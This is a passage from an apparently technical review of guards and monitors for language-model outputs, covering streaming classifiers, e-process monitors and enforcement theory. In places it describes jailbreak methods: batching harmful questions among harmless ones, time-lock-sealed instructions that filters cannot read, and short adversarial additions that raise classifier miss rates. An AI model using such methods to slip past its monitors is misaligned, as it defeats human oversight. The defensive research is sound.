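Two simple measures made the main model safer. With 64,000 tokens of text, raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safety ratio from 12% to 63%. An instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information raised the average safety ratio from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. The instruction also made GPT-5.2 refuse 13.3% of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 2.3%. The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, so the results may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the instruction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models to replace the commercial ones tested.

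### A complete request in company

In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which the harmful request is complete and in one place. Operators sometimes use batch prompting, which puts several questions into one prompt to avoid repeating shared instructions. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful question on its own also refuses it in a batch of harmless ones.

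Checking every piece of a long input often did not check the whole. Across six models, batch prompts had attack success rates of 52% to 82% on the 100 harmful questions in JailbreakBench, compared with at most 2% when the researchers asked the questions plainly. The models included GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. The batch prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusal, but those instructions alone do not seem to explain the result. On the four models where the researchers tested the same instructions with a single question, the attack succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 52% to 66% with a batch.

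Prompt length doesn't explain the result either. Padding a batch from 936 to 4,000 tokens with irrelevant text changed the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 82% to 79%.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, offer a better clue. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at the end of the harmful question gave a probability of 0.907 that the text was harmful. A probe at the end of the whole prompt gave 0.846 for a batch of two questions, but only 0.171 for a batch of ten. The information that the question was harmful was present at the end of that question, but had largely faded by the time the model began answering the batch of ten.

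Guards had a similar problem. Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the harmful questions on their own, but only 27% in batches of nine. Smaller pieces would help in this case, because a guard that scored each question separately would see the same text as in the first test and flag 92% again. An operator therefore has good reason to check both the pieces and the whole, though this would cause more false alarms.

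Kim and colleagues also proposed a fix: training the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, on 500 batches of five questions. In tests on batches of twelve, the average attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 41.3% to 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 28.3% to 0.3% for Phi-4. Training only on good answers was much less effective, leaving rates of 23.8% for Llama and 10.0% for Phi-4. After DPO, accuracy on batched maths problems changed by about two points, up for Llama and down for Phi-4, so the models had not simply learned to refuse batches.

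The result is impressive for two small open models against a known attack, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could get around the training by changing the structure of the batch.

### A filter that reads everything and still fails

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a guard with much less computing time than the model it protects can fail even if its window is large enough for any input.

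Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the version they use, opening the message requires the value of

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes can calculate this quickly. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and that extra processors do not speed this up.

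A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices as it goes. Ball and colleagues show how to replace those choices with a sealed harmful instruction, which looks random to anyone without time to open it. The resulting prompt looks like any other. They then construct a model that recovers the choices, opens the seal and follows the instruction. For any filter $F$ that runs much faster than this model,

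$$\Pr[F \text{ accepts a harmful prompt}] \approx \Pr[F \text{ accepts an ordinary prompt}].$$

A filter that accepts 99% of ordinary prompts will therefore accept about 99% of the harmful ones. It can block the attack only if it also blocks almost all ordinary prompts.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that ordinary prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that an operator with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. That argument seems hasty, since an operator might reasonably pay to have a second capable model check the first.

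The theorem's biggest limitation is that it shows only that some model of this kind exists. Ball and colleagues built theirs to open sealed instructions and obey them. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show whether any deployed model has the weakness, or how often real guards miss the prompts people send.

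A related theorem covers filters that read the prompt and the answer together, as some newer guards do. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Its definition of harm is also contrived, because whether an answer is harmful depends on a sealed message that the filter cannot open in time.

In both theorems the filter receives the whole text at once, so neither result concerns fragmentation. Against the first attack, the filter needs more computing time, not a larger window. In the medical record example, by contrast, a guard that scores each page separately will miss the allergy however long it runs, while a guard that keeps a few words in memory can catch it with almost no computation.

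Testers can check whether a guard missed harmful text because it was split by putting the pieces together in one window and running the same guard again. If the guard now flags the text, splitting caused the failure. If it still passes the text, a larger window won't help. The test requires all the pieces, which an operator may not be able to match up if they came from different accounts.

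## Which safety requirements can be enforced before a response is complete?

A guard that watches a streamed response must decide whether to show each piece before the model has written the rest, so it can't put all the pieces in one window and reread them. Computer scientists worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce under this restriction long before language models existed. Their answer starts from a distinction between safety and liveness.

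### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its final state forever) and a property as a set of runs. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. The bad thing must happen at an identifiable point, after which no continuation of the run can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and any partial run can still be continued so that it does.

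In this technical sense, "never show the administrator's password" is a safety property, while "mention the maximum dose somewhere" is a liveness property because the model can always add the dose later.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be the set of runs that are in $P$ or outside $\bar P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every partial run has a continuation in $L$. Otherwise, all continuations of some partial run would be in $\bar P$ but outside $P$, and removing them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, contradicting the definition of $\bar P$.

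### Guards that can only stop the stream

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before it happens and can only allow the step or terminate the run. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The paper models these monitors as security automata, which change state as they read each step and terminate the run if the current state has no move for that step. For example, a policy might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no move for sending. The one bit of memory that repaired the toy filter serves the same purpose as these two states.

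Such a monitor can enforce a requirement only if the requirement is prefix-closed. Write $A$ for the set of acceptable texts, $u$ for the text so far and $v$ for a continuation. Prefix closure means that

$$\forall u:\; u \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; (\forall v:\; uv \notin A).$$

In other words, an unacceptable beginning never becomes acceptable, so every beginning of an acceptable response is itself acceptable.

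Suppose a requirement lacks this feature, so that some $u$ is unacceptable by itself but $uv$ is acceptable. A guard that allows $uv$ has to show $u$ first. If the model stops or the connection fails at that point, the user is left with $u$. Since the guard must allow or block $u$ before it is known whether $v$ will follow, it will sometimes either leave unacceptable text on the screen or block an acceptable response.

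Schneider also requires that the monitor can reject any bad run after finitely many steps. Requirements that meet these conditions are safety properties, but some safety properties can't be enforced. For example, a monitor can't enforce a ten-second limit on how long users wait, because it can't stop time. Other requirements don't concern single runs, such as the requirement that a response not leak a secret through its wording. Whether it does depends on what the model would have written if the secret had been different.

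Some guarantees for language models assume prefix closure. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* defines harm so that a harmful response remains harmful whatever tokens follow. This is plausible for working instructions for a weapon, since a disclaimer at the end does not remove them, but it is false for some ordinary sentences, which later words can make harmless.

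### "Taking ten tablets"

Suppose a user asks what would get rid of a headache fastest, and the model answers "Taking ten tablets would be fatal." The complete answer is a useful warning. But if it arrives in two chunks, with the break after "tablets", the screen briefly shows only "Taking ten tablets", which reads as advice.

The guard must deal with that chunk before it knows how the sentence ends:

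| What the guard does with "Taking ten tablets" | If the next chunk is "would be fatal" | If the next chunk is "is quite safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it at once | The user gets the full warning | The guard can block the new chunk, but the fragment stays on the screen |
| Stops the response | The user loses a useful warning | The user sees nothing harmful |
| Holds it until the next chunk arrives | The user gets the full warning slightly later | The guard can block both chunks |

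However accurate its classifier, a guard that must decide immediately can't tell the two cases apart, because the text it has seen is identical in both. It could predict which ending is more likely, but the accuracy of trained guards' predictions would have to be measured.

The operator could instead make the requirement stricter and forbid any response that has a dangerous beginning. The stricter requirement is prefix-closed, so a guard can enforce it by stopping the stream. However, the model can no longer give the warning in this word order, although "It would be fatal to take ten tablets" is still allowed. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the original one too, but may rule out acceptable runs or, in the extreme case, every run.

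A looser requirement would be to stop the response only when no continuation could make it acceptable. This would preserve every acceptable answer, but it would catch very little bad advice, because a model can nearly always retract the advice by adding "None of that is true."

### What holding back buys

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can do more than stop a run. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets out is acceptable, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't alter runs that were already acceptable. Monitors that can only halt a run can meet both requirements only for safety properties.

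Edit automata can also suppress actions and insert new ones. They can let a program continue as if its actions had taken effect, while withholding those actions from the outside world until they form an acceptable sequence, and then release them together. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method enforces any property if every run eventually ends, doing nothing is acceptable, and a computer can decide whether any finite run is acceptable.

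Language models have a maximum response length, so every response ends. A guard that holds back the whole response can therefore enforce any requirement it can check on a complete text. This is the same as whole-output checking, so the user sees nothing until the response has been completed and checked.

Holding back less text reduces the wait. Suppose every acceptable response reaches a point where it could acceptably stop at least once every $g$ chunks. The guard then has to hold at most $g-1$ chunks while it waits for the next one. If each chunk has $c$ tokens and the model writes $r$ tokens per second, the longest delay, ignoring the time the guard takes to compute, is

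$$\frac{(g-1)\,c}{r} \text{ seconds}.$$

With ten-token chunks at 50 tokens per second, the tablet warning needs $g=2$ and a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the words that make a passage acceptable come 30 chunks later, the delay is 6 seconds. Holding back a full 1,000-token response delays its opening by almost 20 seconds. Apart from the time the check takes, the last word arrives no later than it would without holding text back, so the user mostly just starts reading later.

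No fixed limit on the delay covers every response, because the qualification may come just after the limit. *SentGuard* holds back one sentence at a time, which is enough for the tablet warning but not for "The leaflet says to take ten tablets. The leaflet is wrong, and that dose would kill you."

A monitor can't hold back some actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for a reply, which will never come if the monitor secretly withholds the email. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this to AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as payments. Ray proves that a guard that decides before each action can enforce only safety properties, even with perfect information about the actions so far. Such a guard cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because blocking a payment interferes with an acceptable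 run, while allowing it may leave the payment unconfirmed.

A conversation has the same limitation as the email. The user's next message depends on the reply, so a guard can't wait to see the fifth message before releasing the first reply. It can hold back output only until the end of the turn, even if the operator would accept a longer delay.

### An exact guarantee for simple patterns

A guard can give an exact guarantee on a stream if the rule is narrow. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) considers rules that a response breaks if two text patterns both occur anywhere in it. The guard runs an automaton for each pattern, updates both with each new chunk before the user sees it, and withholds the chunk that completes the pair. Frost proves that this always gives the same decision as rescanning the full text so far. In 101,653 test cases, neither of two implementations made a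 wrong decision. The tests used a product from a company Frost founded.

Overlapping windows could not give this guarantee, because some patterns allow any amount of text between their opening and closing words. The automaton only has to store the fact that the opening words occurred.

Even these rules can lack prefix closure. One of Frost's examples looks for the whole words "color" and "shape", so "color shape" breaks the rule but "color shapes" doesn't. If a chunk ends after "shape", the monitor blocks the text, even though the next letter might have been an "s". If "shapes" arrives in one chunk, the monitor lets it through. A full rescan would make the same two decisions, so the theorem is correct, but whether the same text gets through depends on where the chunks end. Holding back one more character would fix this, because the next character shows whether the word has ended.

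Frost is careful to say that the theorem concerns written patterns and not harm in general. A paraphrase would get past them.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a more flexible system called TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a sequence of events and checks it against rules about what has happened so far. It can check a rule such as "a drift alarm fires within $k$ steps", but not a limit on the rate of false positives over recent messages, because the basic logic can't do arithmetic. The events can also be uncertain. For example, only a fallible classifier can detect whether an email contains personal data, so a guarantee for a monitor built on such a classifier has to be statistical.

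### Two hundred chances to be wrong

Repeated checks multiply false alarms on a stream, as they did across the windows of a long document. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless text 1% of the time, a guard runs it 200 times during a long response, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Errors on successive prefixes are unlikely to be independent, because each prefix contains the previous one. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall on the same harmless responses, to 100%, if each error falls on a different one.

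The operator could require stronger evidence before each check flags a response. With 200 independent checks, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% requires a rate of about 0.005% per check, and a classifier that flags so rarely will miss more harm. The operator would also need to know the number of checks in advance, but nobody knows how long a response will be until it ends.

### Evidence that accumulates

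Statisticians have a better method, which is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at each check that the run is a bad one. The odds are set so that the bets gain nothing on average if the run is in fact good. Let $M_t$ be the gambler's money after $t$ checks. Then $M_0 = 1$, $M_t$ is never negative, and on good runs

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid M_0,\dots,M_{t-1}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

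This is the basic form of an e-process. A large $M_t$ is evidence that the run is bad, because a gambler rarely gets rich from bets that don't pay on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise. For any allowed false-alarm rate $\alpha$,

$$\Pr_{\text{good run}}\left[\text{at some } t,\; M_t \ge 1/\alpha\right] \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching $1/\alpha$, and let $q$ be the probability of getting there. The average final amount is at least $q/\alpha$ but can't exceed the initial £1, so $q \le \alpha$. This argument doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the bound holds even if the guard checks after every token, however long the response is. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

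The natural choice for $M_t$ is a likelihood ratio. If $s_1,\dots,s_t$ are the classifier's scores so far,

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}.$$

Suppose a classifier independently flags 1% of checks on good runs and 10% on bad ones. Each flag multiplies $M_t$ by 10, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.91. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 100, so a single flag is never enough. On a bad run, the alarm takes at least 32 checks on average. Raising the alarm on the first flag would take only ten checks on average, but it would also interrupt 87% of good runs that last 200 checks. If the guard checks once per sentence, 32 sentences may be far too long to wait. The method works well when a run goes wrong gradually, but poorly when the harm fits in a few lines.

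### From theory to a working monitor

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied this to AI agents that work through a task in steps. A separate verifier model scores each step, and the monitor is meant to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer.

Nobody knows the true distributions of scores, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio. For each step $t$, they train a classifier $\hat g_t$ to predict from the scores so far whether the final answer will be correct. With $\hat\pi$ as the overall share of correct runs, Bayes' rule gives

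$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

But Ville's inequality no longer applies, because an estimated ratio may grow on good runs. The method therefore replaces the threshold $1/\alpha$ with a measured one. It records the highest value that $\hat M_t$ reaches in each of a separate set of good runs, then chooses a threshold that, with confidence $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of good runs will ever exceed. The number of runs in this set, $n$, must satisfy $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that means at least 299 runs, the same number needed to certify a failure rate below 1%. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

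On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they compared E-valuator with four other methods. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator and three of the others gave these results:

| Method | False alarms on good runs | Bad runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a measured threshold | 12% | 36% |
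| E-valuator (estimated ratio with a measured threshold) | 31% | 78% |

A recalibrated version of the verifier score, not shown here, did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit. E-valuator detected more bad runs than any other method that reliably stayed within it. Few operators would accept a monitor that interrupts 31% of good runs.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simpler monitor works about as well. It raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by counting how many whole runs trigger an alarm at any point, so the calibration already allows for repeated checking. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, for example, they would choose the highest threshold at which no more than four runs trigger an alarm.

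The tests used maths problems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and two sets of harmful exchanges. The simple monitors stayed within their limits throughout. A version of E-valuator that used the threshold $1/\alpha$ with estimated ratios exceeded its limit on Mistral when that limit was set at 5% and 10%. The measured threshold is designed to prevent this failure.

On the maths problems, the E-valuators detected more of the wrong answers than the simple monitors, but later. The simple monitors raised their alarms about halfway through, on average. The timing comparison covers only the runs that each monitor detected, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower. If the text is harmful, the user has already seen half of it when an alarm comes halfway through, unless the guard was holding the text back.

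An operator who worries about false alarms can also require a second check before acting on an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses e-processes to decide when a model has written enough, and proves that an extra check preserves the error bound if it can only delay the decision. The same reasoning applies to alarms, though more harmful text may be released during any delay.

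### The bound on false alarms doesn't cover missed harm

In these experiments, the main guarantee is that a good run triggers an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. It doesn't limit how often a harmful run passes without an alarm, so even a monitor that never raises one satisfies it.

Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, to score conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. All the monitors kept false alarms within the limit, but each detected fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. On the other dataset, with a classifier trained for it, detection was close to 100%. The false-alarm guarantee was the same in both cases, and the difference in detection came entirely from the quality of the scores.

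Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses in their method bounds missed harm instead. The gambler then bets that the run is good, and the monitor has to treat every run as harmful until there is enough evidence that it is good. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses an e-process this way to bound the probability of certifying something unsafe. For a streamed response, this means holding text back until the guard clears it. If harmful and harmless responses begin the same way, the guard can't clear either until they diverge.

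Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated their simple monitor to limit missed errors on the maths problems. It stayed within the limit, but at strict settings it raised many false alarms. They count a miss only when a run has no alarm at any point, so an alarm on the last line counts as a success even if the user has read everything above it.

Ray's experiments show that limiting a classifier's miss rate can make it block most harmless instructions. Ray calibrated 23 classifiers to detect malicious instructions to an AI agent. With a limit of 10%, one of the better classifiers missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a limit of 5%, every classifier had to block everything, probably because of the sample size and not the classifiers. Ray had 35 malicious examples and used half for calibration, and the standard correction for a sample of $n$ adds $1/(n+1)$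 to the estimated miss rate. With 18 examples that is 5.3%, so even a perfect classifier's estimated miss rate would have exceeded the limit.

### Calibration data that stop matching

All these measured thresholds are valid only if the calibration runs are exchangeable with the runs the monitor will be used on, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this is hard to justify for a deployed system, because users adapt to earlier answers, the documents a model retrieves change, and companies update their models. Xie recommends monitoring for such changes and, after detecting one, suspending the old guarantee until the operator has recalibrated. Anytime validity protects against checking too often, but it doesn't correct for calibrating on the wrong data.

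Adding a guard can change how an agent behaves. When Ray reran 389 agent tasks with and without a guard, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient guard, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so runs recorded without a guard may not show how the guarded system will behave.

An adaptive attacker deliberately causes a mismatch by looking for harmful runs that score like good ones. Pratap and colleagues found that a monitor that accumulated evidence over a conversation raised no alarm in most conversations that ended in a jailbreak. An adaptive attacker has no reason to change the false-alarm rate on honest users, so the guarantee on that rate may hold while the monitor misses most of the harm.

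Ray calculates what happens to a bound on missed harm. Suppose calibration limits the probability of an unsafe run of $H$ steps to $\delta$, and an attacker can then raise the miss rate at each step by at most $\eta$ by altering the text that the classifier sees. The bound becomes

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe run}] \le \min\{1,\; \delta + H\eta\}.$$

In Ray's tests, one fixed addition of 16 tokens raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 classifiers. Even at 20 points, the bound reaches 100% after five steps, so it guarantees nothing. An operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating more strictly, but only with proof that $\eta$ is below $\delta/H$. For a limit $\delta$ of 5% over $H = 5$ steps, $\eta$ must be below one percentage point. Testing more attacks can't prove this, because each test shows only that $\eta$ is at least as large as the increase in the miss rate that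 attack caused.

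## How well do guards judge unfinished responses?

A streaming monitor can detect harm only if its classifier gives useful scores to unfinished responses. Most safety classifiers were trained on complete responses and make many more mistakes on unfinished ones.

### Why accuracy falls on prefixes

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on complete responses, then tested each one on complete responses and on every prefix of those same responses. In the prefix test, a response counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of prefixes. For each classifier, the researchers chose the number between one and ten that gave the best results on separate data.

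| Classifier | Harmless responses flagged: complete | Harmless responses flagged: prefixes | Harmful responses missed: complete | Harmful responses missed: prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 3.1% | 9.3% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

False alarms caused most of the drop in performance, and the largest classifier had the biggest drop. Repeated checking explains part of this. Another likely cause is that training on finished text gives a classifier no examples of text that breaks off.

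The missing words can also change the meaning, as in the tablet warning. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing context can hide harm too, because a jailbroken model may express something harmful in words that look innocent until the rest of the response arrives.

The rate of false alarms depends on the material. In the *SentGuard* experiments, Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed for complete responses, flagged 15% of the safe responses in one test set at some point as they grew, but 59% in another. The responses in the second set included the model's reasoning as well as its answer. A model deciding whether to refuse may well discuss the harmful request first, which could explain some of the extra false alarms.

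A developer can train on prefixes instead, but then every prefix needs a label. The obvious choice is to copy the label of the finished response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain the drawback. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless sentence, and only one of them goes on to something harmful. For that sentence, training looks for the score $q$ that minimises

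$$-\log q - \log(1-q),$$

which is $q = 1/2$. The classifier learns to treat a harmless sentence as an even bet.

### Labelling single words

Li and colleagues avoided copied labels by labelling individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 requests with responses. A language model marks each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, a simple rule marks content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and leaves out words like "of". Li and colleagues chose this rule after two more sophisticated methods gave poor labels. The rule is still crude, because it marks even a word like "kitchen" as harmful when it appears in a harmful sentence.

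They used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each new token and stops the response once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold. During training, a second component judges the whole response, and a penalty discourages the two from contradicting each other. Let $c_{\text{hol}}$ be the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful, and $c_{\text{tok}}$ the highest score of any token. Training pushes up the value of

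$$1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}},$$

which is low only when the response looks harmful as a whole but none of its tokens does.

The largest version flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. The ordinary classifier of the same size missed slightly less harm on prefixes but flagged 36.8% of harmless responses.

On average, the monitor needed the first 18% of a harmful response to detect it. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so that is roughly 75 words. About a third of the words in these responses are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so a user will often have read some of them before the monitor stops the response.

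Waiting for more flagged tokens reduces false alarms but increases this exposure. As Li and colleagues raised $k$, the share of flagged responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from 99% to 91%.

### Finding the point where a response turns unsafe

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two versions of a guard. One reads complete responses. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, adds a small classifier that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as it arrives. Operators can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

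*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the streaming version is trained. Its training data mark the earliest token at which a response becomes unsafe. Every prefix before that token is labeled safe and every later one is labeled unsafe or controversial, which builds prefix closure into the labels.

The Qwen team describes the loss of accuracy as modest. On six sets of responses, the 8-billion-parameter version for complete text had an average F1 of 83.6 in strict mode, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version. (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms.)

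Wang and colleagues found a larger difference between streaming and complete-text guards on harder material, using the smallest Qwen3Guard models to protect the older GPT-4o. On sensitive but harmless requests, the over-refusal rate was 28.4% with the streaming guard and 17.1% with the complete-text guard. Jailbreaks succeeded 17.2% of the time with the streaming guard and 30.3% with the complete-text guard. With the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard, over-refusal fell to 11.4%, but the jailbreak success rate rose to 24.0%.

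Their own system, FreoStream, adds a component that reviews the small streaming guard's alarms. When the guard flags a token, this component predicts a summary of what comes next, reasons about the text as a whole, and can overrule the alarm. Over-refusal fell to 7.2%. Jailbreak success also fell, to 12.5%, but that was because the guard was trained further. The added component can only cancel alarms, and without it jailbreak success was 12.0%.

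### Forecasting the rest

"Taking ten tablets" could be the start of a warning or of terrible advice. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to estimate the risk in such cases instead of waiting for the response to become explicitly unsafe. For a request $x$ and a prefix $y_{\le t}$, the quantity it tries to predict is

$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y)\right].$$

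Here $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, $q$ is a distribution over continuations, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). So $V^*$ is the average score of the completed response over continuations drawn from $q$.

Kavumba and colleagues estimated this average by sampling, since it can't be computed exactly. For each training prefix, they had four language models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) each write four continuations at a temperature of 0.7, which gives moderately varied text. The complete-text version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16 results, and the average score became the training target. If 14 continuations of "Taking ten tablets" were harmless warnings and two were dangerous advice, the target would be 0.125.

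A classifier trained on copied labels also learns an average over endings, but only over the endings in its training data, usually one per prefix. Sampling gives a much less noisy target but doesn't remove the underlying uncertainty. If a guard correctly predicted a 0.125 chance of a dangerous ending and showed the text, it would still let that ending through one time in eight.

On 813 unsafe responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6%, intervened late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode intervened on time in 89.9%, intervened late in 2.2% and missed 7.9%, or about 24 more responses than StreamGuard missed.

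Kavumba and colleagues define "on time" generously. The test data mark the sentence in which each response turns unsafe, not the exact word, so they counted any intervention up to the end of that sentence as on time. A guard that triggers on the sentence's last word gets full credit, although a user could already have read nearly all of the sentence if the output isn't buffered. If that sentence is the only dangerous part, the intervention blocks almost none of the dangerous content.

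The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses, so they are a poor test of how guards handle responses that begin well and go wrong later. A guard that flagged every response within a few words would have scored perfectly, so the false-alarm rate matters. On harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, it was 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which suggests a small but real improvement. Some comparisons ignore timing. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts a response as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers anywhere in it.

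The forecasts depend on how the researchers combine the 16 scores:

| Training target | On time | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The results also depend on which model writes the continuations. The guard was on time in 93.8% of cases when the smaller Llama model wrote all of them, and in 85.9% when the smaller Qwen model did. The guard learns what those models would probably write next, and a jailbroken model may write something else.

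### Releasing one sentence at a time

SentGuard's buffer keeps an unsafe sentence hidden if the guard flags it at the first opportunity. The guard also judges only complete sentences, which are clearer than fragments.

The SentGuard researchers built a training set, StreamSafe, of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut the unsafe responses at several points, mostly near the sentence where harm first appears, and labelled each piece based on the text up to the cut. Training on this set instead of complete responses alone raised the share of unsafe responses caught in the first two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public test set. They argue that a lower threshold for flagging doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the gains persist later in the response. But a lower threshold could also produce gains at every point, and the comparison doesn't include the false-alarm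 rates needed to rule that out.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. It flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point, with a high of 15.2% on one set. The two sentences are counted from the start of the response, even if the harm begins later. If the first sentence is harmful but the guard flags the response only after the second, the buffer has already released the harmful sentence. This could happen often, since on StreamSafe the guard caught 55% of unsafe responses after one sentence and 90% after two.

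Each SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds, and an average response in the tests had 16 pieces of about ten tokens. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. SentGuard instead checks one piece while the model writes the next, so it adds only 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic faced the same choice between accuracy and streaming when it built guards for its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that guides a language model in generating the training examples.

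Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of building each classifier. One generates its classification as the next word after the text, and the other uses an extra layer to produce a score after every token. The first method was more accurate for both inputs and outputs. They used it for inputs, but chose the scoring layer for outputs "despite its lower performance" because it made streaming simpler.

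The researchers trained the output classifier on copied labels and, as training went on, gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches how the guard works in use, since it can't undo a stop.

The researchers also checked whether the guard stopped responses early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The researchers cut off each response at the point where the output classifier had blocked it, and a language model judged whether the visible part was already harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The rate among responses that the output classifier stopped must be higher, because the input classifier had blocked some attempts before the model wrote anything.

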